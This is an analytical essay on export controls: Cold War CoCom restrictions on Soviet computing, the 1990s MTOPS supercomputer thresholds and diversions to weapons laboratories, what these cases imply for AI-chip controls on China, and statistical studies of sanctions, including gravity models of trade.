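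The Commerce Department denied less than 5% of the 1978 applications for exports to the Soviet Union, according to a Senate report cited in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution. The figure covers all goods, not only computers, and counts only filed applications, which firms had little reason to submit if they expected a refusal.

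### Estimates of the Soviet lag

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls on the Soviet electronics sector contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno, who report the estimate, do not make clear whether the controls added two to five years or only helped maintain a lead of that length. Mountain was also judging a policy he had helped run.

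The most detailed estimates are in the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment that the agency has since declassified. It used information available up to November 1984 and treated each technology separately.

| Technology | American lead, in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 |
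| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

The estimated Soviet lag in supercomputers was at least nine years. Cray Research delivered the first American commercial supercomputer, the Cray-1, in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. The agency thought the American lead in all major computer technologies would grow by one to three years by 1986.

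Six months later, the US Department of Defense's public white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gave a different impression. It estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, and attributed this mostly to Soviet purchases and diversions of Western equipment.

The later figure agrees with the CIA's, but the earlier estimate of 10 to 12 years is hard to reconcile with the CIA's list, which dates the first Soviet microprocessors to 1976, only five years after Intel's first. The earlier estimate must therefore reflect something broader than the date of a first product, perhaps the ability to make good chips in quantity. If so, the gap appears to shrink partly because the two estimates measure different things.

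### What a gap in years measures

The CIA compared the date on which an American product first reached a customer with the date of the first equivalent Soviet product. This is easy when the Soviet product is a copy, such as the SM-4 minicomputer, which Soviet engineers modelled on the PDP-11 from the American company DEC. But a copy always comes after the original, so this method always produces a lag, and part of that lag is the time that copying takes.

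First delivery dates also don't measure production volume. DEC had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11s by the end of 1981, while a Soviet official in 1979 hoped that the SM production line would make 1,000 machines a year by 1982. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000. The agency also thought that, after accounting for quantity, quality and value for money, ordinary Soviet mainframe users were about four years further behind than the delivery dates suggested.

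The nine-year lag in supercomputers depends on how a supercomputer is defined. A Moscow institute had been building five to ten of its Elbrus computers a year since 1979, about as many as Cray Research delivered, but the CIA did not count the Elbrus-1 as a supercomputer. Its largest standard version had an advertised speed of 12 million operations per second, which the agency thought optimistic. The Elbrus-1's successor, designed for more than 100 million, was not yet in production. If the CIA had counted the Elbrus-1, the lag would have been three years.

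Seymour Goodman, an American specialist on Soviet computing, examined five technologies separately in *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry*, a chapter in *The Politics of East-West Trade*. They were large scientific computers, magnetic disks, microelectronic components, software and ferrite core memory, an older kind of memory that stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. Export controls can work much better on some of these than on others, a difference that a single figure for the Soviet lag would not show.

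Software is the most informative of the five. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to reverse-engineer an American microprocessor, whereas a novice could copy a stolen program immediately. If lack of access had been the main problem, the software gap should have been among the smallest, but it was five to ten years. Programmers were badly paid, heard little from users and duplicated one another's work because of secrecy. The CIA also listed poor Soviet hardware as a cause, so controls on machines may still have held back software indirectly.

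### Ryad and the choice to copy IBM

In the late 1950s, Soviet computing was a serious challenge to the West's. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a University of Maryland history thesis, traces how the country gave up much of its own work. In 1967, within months of the United States relaxing its export rules for Eastern Europe, the Soviet leadership passed a resolution that made foreign computers part of its plan for expanding production. Scientists who had been designing their own machines were reassigned to reverse-engineer Western ones.

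The Soviet Union and its allies modelled their Ryad ("series") mainframes on IBM's System/360, and the second generation on IBM's System/370. Copying a proven design saved them much of the cost of research. It also saved most of the cost of software, because the machines could run IBM's. In 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

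Both generations of Ryad reached users about seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. Copying therefore let Soviet industry keep its lag behind IBM from growing, but gave it no way to catch up. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

### The state acquisition programme

Copying on this scale needed a steady supply of Western documents and hardware. The Defense Department's white paper described two Soviet programmes that provided it.

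The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, ran the first. Weapon designers in 12 industries told the VPK what they needed, and it drew up a list of "requirements" with a budget for each. It then assigned them to the KGB, to military intelligence (the GRU) and to other collectors. One requirement asked for technical documents on the IBM 370 for the Ryad designers. Another was for an American memory-chip tester, which Soviet agents obtained and engineers copied, saving several hundred man-years of development. According to the white paper:

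- The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power.
- From 1976 to 1980 collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements and brought in over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents.
- In the early 1980s more than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited.
- The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners met 60 to 70% of the satisfied requirements.

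The second programme bought equipment in bulk for factories, through the Ministry of Foreign Trade and a network of private traders. Over about ten years it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it legally. The white paper reported that over 300 firms in more than 30 countries had diverted goods, and estimated that as many as 100 million integrated circuits a year might be reaching the Soviet bloc this way.

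Much of this information came from Soviet records that a KGB insider leaked under the code name Farewell. The records are unusually direct evidence, but the people who compiled them wanted to justify their programme's budget. The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings, yet considered the totals conservative. It was also arguing for stricter controls, so errors on both sides were probably towards exaggeration.

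Even if the white paper's figures are taken at face value, Soviet collectors wholly or partly met only about a third of their requirements each year. About 90% of the documents they obtained were unclassified, and most of those were under no export or company restriction either, so controls could hardly have stopped them. The white paper also conceded that the basic time the Soviet Union needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same, although the weapons were better.

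### Smugglers and what enforcement achieved

Between 1977 and 1980 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, used companies in California to divert American chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc in bulk. The companies bought the equipment by telling manufacturers that it would stay in the United States, then shipped it through West Germany.

Richard Mueller, another West German, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries and met his Soviet customers in Moscow. The Defense Department estimated that he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven DEC VAX computers, which engineers used to design chips. His dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany had bought them in the United States. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

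Galeev and Sastry write that the Bruchhausen and VAX cases directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design. This seems doubtful for the VAX shipment, because much of it never arrived. They also note that only one evasion in CoCom's history drew a strong policy response from Washington.

In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. Toshiba Machine had refused to sell until it learned that French firms were supplying similar equipment. The Norwegian paperwork listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese paperwork listed them as older models that CoCom did not restrict. The suppliers kept updating the software in the Soviet Union until 1984. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. American intelligence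 analysts did not notice the propellers until 1987.

The United States then imposed sanctions on the Norwegian supplier and banned imports from Toshiba Machine. Galeev and Sastry think that rivalry with Japan's technology industry made the response harsher. The penalties may have frightened other sellers, but by then the shipyard had been using the machines for years.

### Controls or poor absorption

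The Soviet Union fell behind in computing despite large leaks in the export controls. Either the controls stopped more than the list of leaks suggests, or Soviet industry could not make good use of the technology it obtained.

Levin and colleagues favour the second explanation. They report that even the studies designed to measure the effect of the controls found no substantial evidence that it was large. Their main argument is that the gap did not close between 1969, when the United States relaxed its policy, and 1979, when it tightened it. If the controls had been the main obstacle, the gap should have begun to close in those years.

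This test is weaker than it looks because the relaxation was only partial, with the most powerful computers still under safeguards or unavailable, and because American companies were improving their own products quickly. The gap may have narrowed in military microelectronics. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let Soviet engineers catch up faster than expected in applying integrated circuits to weapons. If leakage helped them catch up, tighter controls would presumably have slowed them.

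Philip Hanson, an economist whose 1981 book is the standard study of Soviet imports of Western technology, accepted both explanations. In Lind and Mastanduno's account, he concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay progress. He also documented how badly Soviet factories absorbed the technology they bought. For example, managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned with both hands, three times counterclockwise.

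Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on absorption, concluding that the USSR "was thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". Planners judged managers by whether they met production quotas, and installing new technology put the quota at risk. A factory that wanted to try something new often could not get the parts. Agencies might also compete for the same machine. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck plant, military factories, the state tourist agency and the Olympic Committee all pursuing one IBM computer. All the reasons the CIA listed for the lag in computing also concern the Soviet system, including secrecy, poor quality control and officials' fear that computers would loosen their hold on information.

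The best evidence for this view is a case in which the controls played no part. In the mid-1970s a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which withstands radiation well. The contract included enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build more such factories. The plant opened in December 1976 with a capacity of 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of capacity. According to the CIA's information, the Japanese equipment worked but the Soviet metals were too poor in quality.

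The CIA's dates allow a rough estimate of how much of the Soviet lag export controls could have caused. Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. Reverse-engineering took one to four of those years, leaving zero to six years for obtaining the chip and setting up production. Export controls can account for only part of that time. Mountain's figure of two to five years fits within this range, but so would almost any other modest figure.

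Cappiello argues that the controls widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing more than anyone expected, but she attributes this as much to loosening the controls as to the restrictions themselves. In her account, Soviet leaders cut back domestic research because Western computers had become easier to get, and then depended on adversaries who decided what to sell them and when. If she is right, a partial embargo hurt Soviet computing more than a complete one might have. Current claims that chip controls backfire are based on the same reasoning.

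Strong evidence indicates that poor absorption of foreign technology would have kept most of Soviet computing behind even under free trade. The controls probably mattered more for projects that needed the fastest computers. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority projects, but that the lack of very fast ones had probably led to some military systems being cancelled, delayed or weakened, with serious effects on work such as missile defence. The state concentrated its best engineers on these projects, so absorption was less of an obstacle there.

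### How far the case applies to China

Several of CoCom's problems have returned. Lind and Mastanduno compare the exceptions of the 1970s with the waivers that let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send restricted equipment to their factories in China. They also expect lists of controlled items to keep growing, as CoCom's did, until enforcement weakens and allies lose patience. The January 2026 relaxation of controls on H200-class chips does not fit that prediction. It more closely resembles what businesses during the Cold War called "light switch" diplomacy, in which Presidents Carter and Reagan used export restrictions to respond to Soviet behaviour. The 2025 halt and resumption of H20 sales followed the same pattern.

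Cooperation among suppliers is harder now than it was under CoCom. The CoCom countries did at most 10% of their trade with the Warsaw Pact, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* adds that Soviet and Chinese isolation during the Cold War made the controls easier to enforce. There is also no longer a committee like CoCom to make every supplier act on the same day, so Washington negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies can stock up between one country's announcement and the next.

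The United States has more power over foreign companies now than it did under CoCom. When it tried to make European firms follow its sanctions over a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, European governments told the firms to ignore them. Today chip factories depend on American technology, so a company that defies Washington risks losing the means to make its products.

The Soviet and Chinese cases differ most in absorption. Levin and colleagues argued in 2023 that China's research system had organisational problems like the Soviet Union's, such as weak links between universities and companies. Lind and Mastanduno disagree, citing China's dominance in solar panels and batteries and its progress in AI. Events since 2023 support their view. The Soviet Union trailed by seven to eight years in mainframes, whereas Chinese AI models probably trail by less than one.

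Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls will work less well against China than they did against the Soviet Union. But their explanation of the Soviet case also gives a reason to expect the opposite. If Soviet factories could not have used more Western computers, withholding them achieved little. Chinese developers can put almost any chip to good use, so losing a chip to the controls hurts them more than it would have hurt a Soviet ministry, and getting a leaked one helps them more.

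The Soviet Union mostly wanted smuggled computers and drawings so that its engineers could copy them. Even one could be valuable, so an embargo had to be nearly airtight. A few smuggled AI chips, by contrast, are of little use for training a large model, so controls on them can tolerate much more leakage than CoCom could. The closest modern equivalent to the Soviet problem is chipmaking equipment, because a modest number of diverted machines can raise a country's chip output for years, as the 2,500 that reached Soviet factories did.

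## The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s

American export limits on high-performance computers outlived CoCom. In the 1990s they mainly targeted weapons programmes in countries such as Russia, China, India and Iraq, rather than a single Soviet bloc. The rules of that decade are the closest precedent for today's chip controls because they also relied on a performance score that a maker could calculate from a specification sheet.

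### One score and four tiers

The thresholds were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, the score depended only on the hardware and was adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine worked on. It took little account of memory or the links between processors, so two computers with the same score could be suited to very different tasks.

From 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only countries selling supercomputers, jointly controlled a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, which engineering workstations soon passed. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts how an employee of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton about the limit when he visited the company in early 1993. The two governments raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, though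 the Clinton administration had wanted 2,000.

In January 1996 Washington began to vary the limit by destination. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report by Congress's research service, describe four tiers of countries:

- Tier 1, which included Western Europe, Canada and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence.
- Tier 2, which included South America, South Korea and much of South-East Asia, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
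- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East, needed one above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 for anyone.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy nothing.

The exporter decided whether a Tier 3 customer was military or civilian. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, called this a "dishonor system", according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998).

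### How fast the limit rose

The table gives the successive thresholds in MTOPS, taken from McLoughlin and Fergusson. The first two rows give the general definition of a supercomputer, and the others apply to Tier 3.

| In force from | Military users | Civilian users |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| February 2000 | 6,500 | 12,300, then 20,000 |
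| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year on average, but the rise was uneven. The civilian limit for China and Russia stayed at 7,000 for four years and then rose 27-fold in just over two.

Congress caused part of the wait. After news of diversions in 1997, it required exporters to give ten days' notice of any Tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS, and it provided that a higher notification level could take effect only six months after the president justified it. Meanwhile, new desktop computers scored between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS in 2001, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2003 edition, so even the slowest would have counted as a supercomputer in 1994. By 2004 the range was 6,000 to 12,000.

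### The controllability studies

Goodman and colleagues, working at Stanford under a Commerce Department contract, tried to base the threshold on evidence. They argued that such a control makes sense only if some important military tasks need a powerful computer, some hostile country can carry out those tasks, and governments can keep track of the machines. The third condition sets the minimum threshold, and the first sets the maximum.

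To find the floor, the researchers looked for the most powerful computer that nobody could effectively control. A machine was hard to control if it was small, if its maker sold it through dealers, if the basic version cost less than about half a million dollars, and if the owner could upgrade it without help. Companies said they would lose track of a model after somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. The researchers assumed that a model passed out of control two years after its first shipment, once a second-hand market had formed. They also examined the best computers that Russia, China and India could build. These had fallen behind Western workstation-class machines, so Western products set the floor.

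Estimates put the floor at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and projected that it would exceed 16,000 before 2000.

To estimate the ceiling, the researchers used data on some 700 Defense Department uses of high-performance computers and asked a few practitioners for the least computing power they could manage with. One group of tasks, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000. A threshold just under 7,000 would therefore have given up few tasks beyond those already lost, but the floor would overtake it in 1997. The researchers recommended a new review at least every year.

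They also concluded that the original case for the controls had mostly disappeared, because the basic computations of nuclear weapon design and codebreaking already ran on machines below the floor. Their estimates of the computing needed for the remaining tasks may be too high, because they came from Americans used to plentiful computing. The researchers acknowledged that scientists with less powerful machines sometimes find methods that need less computing.

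Georgia Tech, where Goodman later worked, credits *Building on the Basics* with providing much of the basis for the policy that Clinton announced in October 1995. The new civilian limit of 7,000 fits the study's advice, but the military limit of 2,000 was less than half the lowest limit the researchers thought anyone could enforce.

CISAC's 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, applied the same three tests. The researchers judged the controls still viable, but "much weaker than in the past" because they could find few tasks that were vital, within a hostile country's abilities and severely held back without a controllable machine. When the Bureau of Export Administration (BIS's name until 2002) announced the study, it noted that the 1995 team had correctly predicted wide sales of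 computers above 2,000 MTOPS by 1997. This was an easy test of the team's forecasting, since the team had already put the floor at twice that level.

The later thresholds are harder to explain. The floor in the 1995 study rises by about a third each year. At that pace it would have reached roughly 30,000 MTOPS by March 2002, when the actual threshold rose to 190,000. Commercial computers probably improved faster than the researchers projected, and officials probably also stopped trying to control everything they could. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that Intel's Itanium chip prompted the 2002 increase. One Itanium scored 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, exactly the new limit.

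In *Export Controls* (1998), the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had also not determined the performance levels at which particular countries could use these computers for military purposes. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce a list of military tasks from the two studies. The most demanding, processing signals from sonar arrays towed behind ships, starts at 120,000 MTOPS, so the 2002 threshold was above the starting level of every task on the list.

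### Commodity processors and clusters

The floor rose because expensive and cheap computers came to use the same parts. Developing a fast processor cost billions of dollars, and only the markets for personal computers and workstations were large enough to recover that cost. By 1995 most makers of large parallel computers were buying workstation processors and joining them together.

The simplest way to join processors was inside one cabinet, with shared memory. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold such a machine for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could buy the small version, which needed no licence, and plug in more processor boards later. The Defense Department warned in 1998 that a foreign buyer could declare a computer below 7,000 MTOPS and then add processors that each fell below the reporting level.

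Clustering went further by letting users link separate workstations over an ordinary office network and coordinate them with free software. No export rule could stop this without stopping sales of workstations. But the networks of 1995 were ten to a hundred times worse than a supercomputer's internal links in both capacity and delay, so clusters worked best on jobs that split into independent pieces. In one set of tests, most jobs gained little speed from adding machines beyond eight to twelve. Clusters also did badly on weather models, where each part of the calculation constantly needs results from neighbouring parts.

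For this reason Goodman and colleagues did not use clusters to set the floor for the control threshold. But they estimated that about two-thirds of the military research and development programmes they examined could run acceptably on clusters or networks of computers that export controls could not effectively restrict. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were already clustering lower-end American machines.

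India went furthest in replacing restricted imports with its own machines. A proposed sale of a Cray supercomputer to India collapsed in 1993 after a long licence review. By then Indian engineers had built the Param 8600 from 64 commercial processors, and they later installed over 30 Param machines at home and abroad. American industry saw this as proof that the review had lost a sale and created a competitor. Supporters of the controls answered that the review had delayed Indian weapons work by four years. Johnston reports both arguments, but neither side had evidence of what India's weapons designers would have done with a Cray.

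### Diversions to weapons laboratories

In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several Silicon Graphics computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The machines scored about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military users. According to Johnston, the GAO calculated that the laboratory could reach 9,000 or even 14,000 by clustering them. Silicon Graphics said the buyer had described the work as environmental science. The laboratory stated on its website that it designed nuclear explosives, and a Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a weapons design centre.

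The other Russian laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained 16 IBM computers after Washington had refused licences. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Washington demanded the computers back, but after two years of talks it settled for their move to a civilian computing centre in the same town in October 1999. The laboratory's head of computational mathematics, Ivan Sofronov, knew the American debate well, having written *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper about which machines governments could control, with Goodman, Wolcott and others.

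The best-documented Chinese case began in December 1996, when a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery it was resold to a buyer in Changsha, where it arrived in March 1997. The Cox Committee traced the sale in *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users*, a section of its report. The dealer described the Changsha buyer as an educational institute. China's trade ministry later told the American embassy that no such institute existed and that the real buyer was a company with military ties. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

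These cases involved few machines, and they came to light largely by luck. Mikhailov boasted about his purchase, and Milhollin thought Washington would probably not have known otherwise. Official checks were too rare to give a better count. Commerce officials said in April 1997 that 47 American supercomputers were in use in China. After China agreed to allow inspections in June 1998, the Commerce Department completed one inspection by mid-November. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 end-use inspections, some for computers that no longer needed controlling.

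The Chelyabinsk computers also support the 1995 study. At about 4,500 MTOPS, they were in the range that Goodman and colleagues had called uncontrollable, and they reached the laboratory within 13 months of the new military limit taking effect.

### Numbers, makers and links: the comparison with AI chips

AI chips are uncontrollable by the 1995 test, because a maker loses track of a product by the time it has sold several thousand units, and chipmakers have sold millions of AI chips. The controls can still have an effect because a developer needs so many chips. The 16 computers at Arzamas-16 were important enough to prompt two years of diplomacy, whereas 16 H100s fill only two servers.

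The 1990s rules restricted finished computers but let China buy many of the processors needed to build them. At least six companies designed processors that could go into a powerful parallel computer, and the Cox Committee found American-made Pentium chips in over 70% of the personal computers assembled in China. The present rules restrict the processors themselves, along with the memory and factory equipment that China needs to make its own. Most of the world's supply of these processors passes through TSMC. The 1990s are therefore a poor guide to how well a control works when the parts are scarce.

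Export controls on the links between processors have become much less useful. Around 2000 the GAO considered restricting fast network equipment instead of computers, but industry replied that most of that equipment was available elsewhere. BIS tried a link-speed test in October 2022 and dropped it a year later. Developers now routinely run a single training job on tens of thousands of chips, a scale far beyond the clusters of 1995.

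Many weak chips can replace a few strong ones, as they do in Huawei's large linked systems, but this takes more electricity and engineering. Chinese developers today are limited by the number of chips they can get, whereas Indian and Chinese engineers in 1995 could buy plenty of processors but had no good way to connect them.

### Where the thresholds may go next

The record suggests that a fixed limit will eventually catch ordinary products, and that pressure to raise it will follow. CSET's *A Growing Yard*, from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the thresholds for AI chips already catch some general-purpose processors, much as 195 MTOPS caught workstations. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, considers the problem of telling data-centre chips from consumer ones partly intractable.

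Three years ago, the main expectation was that the gap would widen. CNAS (2023) argued that a fixed limit would widen it each year, because chips sold elsewhere would keep improving. This holds only if the government leaves the limit alone. Under the January 2026 rule, chips with a TPP of up to 21,000, 4.4 times the licensing threshold of late 2023, can get case-by-case review. If this counts as a higher limit, the limit has doubled about once a year, as it did in the 1990s. The comparison is loose, because these chips still need a licence and Congress may soon reverse the change. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes growing interest in a sliding scale, which would move the limit by design. The United States had a similar system in the 1990s, but the limit moved whenever industry pressed hard enough.

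Supercomputer controls protected particular tasks, and the computing that each task needed stayed the same or fell. Once ordinary machines could do a task, the control no longer protected it. The frontier of AI is different because the compute it needs grows several-fold a year, so uncontrolled supply may never catch up. For any single dangerous capability, though, the compute needed still stays the same or falls, so uncontrolled supply can catch up, and better algorithms make that happen sooner. If a capability needs 16 times the compute that a restricted developer has, and the developer's stock doubles every year, hardware alone would close the gap in four years. If algorithms also cut the requirement to a third each year, the gap would close in about a year and a half.

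## Statistical studies of sanctions

CoCom and the supercomputer limits are only two cases, but since the 1980s researchers have compiled records of hundreds of economic sanctions and looked for patterns in them. Much of this work measures how often sanctions make a government change its behaviour, which is not the aim of chip controls. Studies of how sanctions affect trade and prices are more useful here, especially studies of the sanctions on Russia since 2022, which cover electronics and machinery that Russia's weapons industry needs.

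### The success rate and Pape's recount

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known collection of sanctions cases. It covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, some of which are split by goal or phase to give 204 observations. Each observation has a score from 1 to 4 for how far the sender (the country imposing the sanctions) got what it wanted, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. An observation counts as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. Sanctions that contributed modestly to a partly achieved goal therefore count as a success (3 × 3), but sanctions that played a minor part in a complete victory do not (4 × 2).

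| Sender's goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Impairing military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Sanctions meant to impair a rival's military potential, the goal closest to that of chip controls, succeeded in 31% of cases. The successes include the Allied measures against Germany in both world wars. Covert action or some form of military pressure accompanied 78% of the successes and 35% of the failures, so the success rate is weak evidence of what trade restrictions achieve by themselves.

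The political scientist Robert Pape thought the whole record far too generous. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back to the previous edition, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. That is a success rate of about 4%. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and no other explanation was more credible. He rejected the other 35 for these reasons:

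- Force decided the outcome in 18 cases. Indian troops, for example, conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948.
- The target made no meaningful concession in eight cases, among them the Arab oil embargo of 1973 against the United States and the Netherlands.
- Six cases were trade disputes, in which both sides were bargaining over money.
- Three cases were too unclear to score.

The disagreement is mostly about what caused governments to concede. When a government gave way soon after a military threat but long after sanctions began, Pape credited the threat unless statements by the government's leaders suggested otherwise. Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 under both American economic pressure and Soviet nuclear threats. Hufbauer and colleagues scored this as a success for sanctions, while Pape attributed it to the Soviet threat, a reading that many historians of the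 crisis would dispute.

Pape's method was also biased toward a lower total, because he re-examined only the claimed successes and so could not correct any cases that the collection had wrongly scored as failures. Kimberly Elliott, one of the collection's compilers, replied in the same journal, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The collection's 2007 edition took account of published criticism and again put the success rate at 34%.

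The Global Sanctions Data Base is newer and much larger. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, describe its fourth release, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The data base's website still listed this release as the latest in July 2026. A new official document or press report can count as a new case, so Yalcin and colleagues warn against reading a rise in cases as an equal rise in economic impact. The data base also scores outcomes, but it is most useful for studying delays because it lists which country sanctioned which in each year, and whether a trade ban was complete or partial. Economists can match this list to trade statistics.

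### Coercion and denial

The success rates of 34% and 4% both measure how often sanctions won concessions from governments. A chip control works if Chinese developers have less compute than they would otherwise have had, whether or not Beijing makes concessions.

Pape distinguished economic sanctions, which inflict economic pain until the target changes its policy, from strategic embargoes, which withhold specific critical goods to prevent or delay military improvements. He left embargoes out of his count because they involve no demands on the target. Chip controls fit his definition of a strategic embargo well, although Washington's on-and-off ban on H20 chips in 2025 made the fit less clear.

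Hufbauer and colleagues scored the sanctions on India and Pakistan as failures because both countries built nuclear weapons, though they had no doubt that withholding key parts, such as centrifuges and triggering mechanisms, had delayed the two programmes by years. By the same scoring, a chip control that put Chinese AI several years behind would count as a failure.

A few patterns in the collection may still apply to export controls, because they concern the target's ability to adjust. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. Hufbauer and colleagues argue that time lets a target find other suppliers, build new alliances and rally support at home. They advise imposing sanctions at full strength from the start instead of tightening them gradually. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in steps from 2022 to 2026, and Chinese companies could prepare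 for each new step.

The link between duration and failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments rarely admit defeat and tend to leave failed sanctions in place. The evidence on outside help is even weaker. Sanctions that aimed to impair military potential failed more often when another power assisted the target, but this finding rests on six cases of assistance, one among the nine successes and five among the 20 failures.

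### How a gravity model works

To measure how sanctions affect trade, economists estimate how much trade there would have been without them, usually with a gravity model. The model is named by analogy with Newton's law of gravity. In its original form, it predicts that trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them.

Modern versions replace size and distance with sets of adjustable terms:

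ln(exports from A to B in a year) = sanction effect + A's exporter term for that year + B's importer term for that year + a fixed term for the pair + error

Country A's exporter term captures whatever affects all of A's exports in that year, such as a recession at home. Country B's importer term does the same for all of B's imports. The fixed term for the pair captures features of the relationship that don't change, such as distance or a shared language. The estimated effect of a sanction is the difference in trade that remains after it begins, compared with pairs of countries that have no sanction.

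For example, suppose A sold B goods worth 100 a year before the sanction. Since then, A's exports in general have grown by 20%, and B's imports in general have shrunk by 10%. The model predicts that without the sanction, A would now sell B 100 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 108 a year. If A actually sells B only 45, the sanction has cut trade by about 58%.

A gravity estimate based only on trade between the sanctioning country and the target can show that a control is stopping direct sales, but not that the target is short of the controlled products. If the target replaces every lost product with one from a third country, the estimated effect is just as large, although the target has lost little.

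### Before, during and after a sanction

*Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) gave the first detailed estimates of timing from the Global Sanctions Data Base. Trade between sender and target was already unusually low before the sanction officially began, fell much further while it was in force, and took about eight years to recover after it ended. The early fall is the opposite of what stockpiling would produce, and may occur because companies that see a political dispute coming stop signing contracts.

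Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, re-estimated the timing with a newer method and reached different conclusions about the start and the end. They used data on trade among 260 countries from 1950 to 2019 and studied complete trade bans that lasted no more than 14 years and ended before 2019. The bans affected 795 pairs of countries. The standard model compares newly sanctioned pairs partly with pairs sanctioned earlier, whose trade may still be affected by those earlier sanctions. Kwon and colleagues instead estimated a separate effect for each group of sanctions and each year, then averaged them.

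| | Dai and colleagues (2021) | Kwon and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sanction | Trade falls early | No significant change |
| While it is in force | Large fall | Fall of 58%, stronger after five years |
| After it ends | Effects fade after about eight years | Trade is near its old level within about a year |

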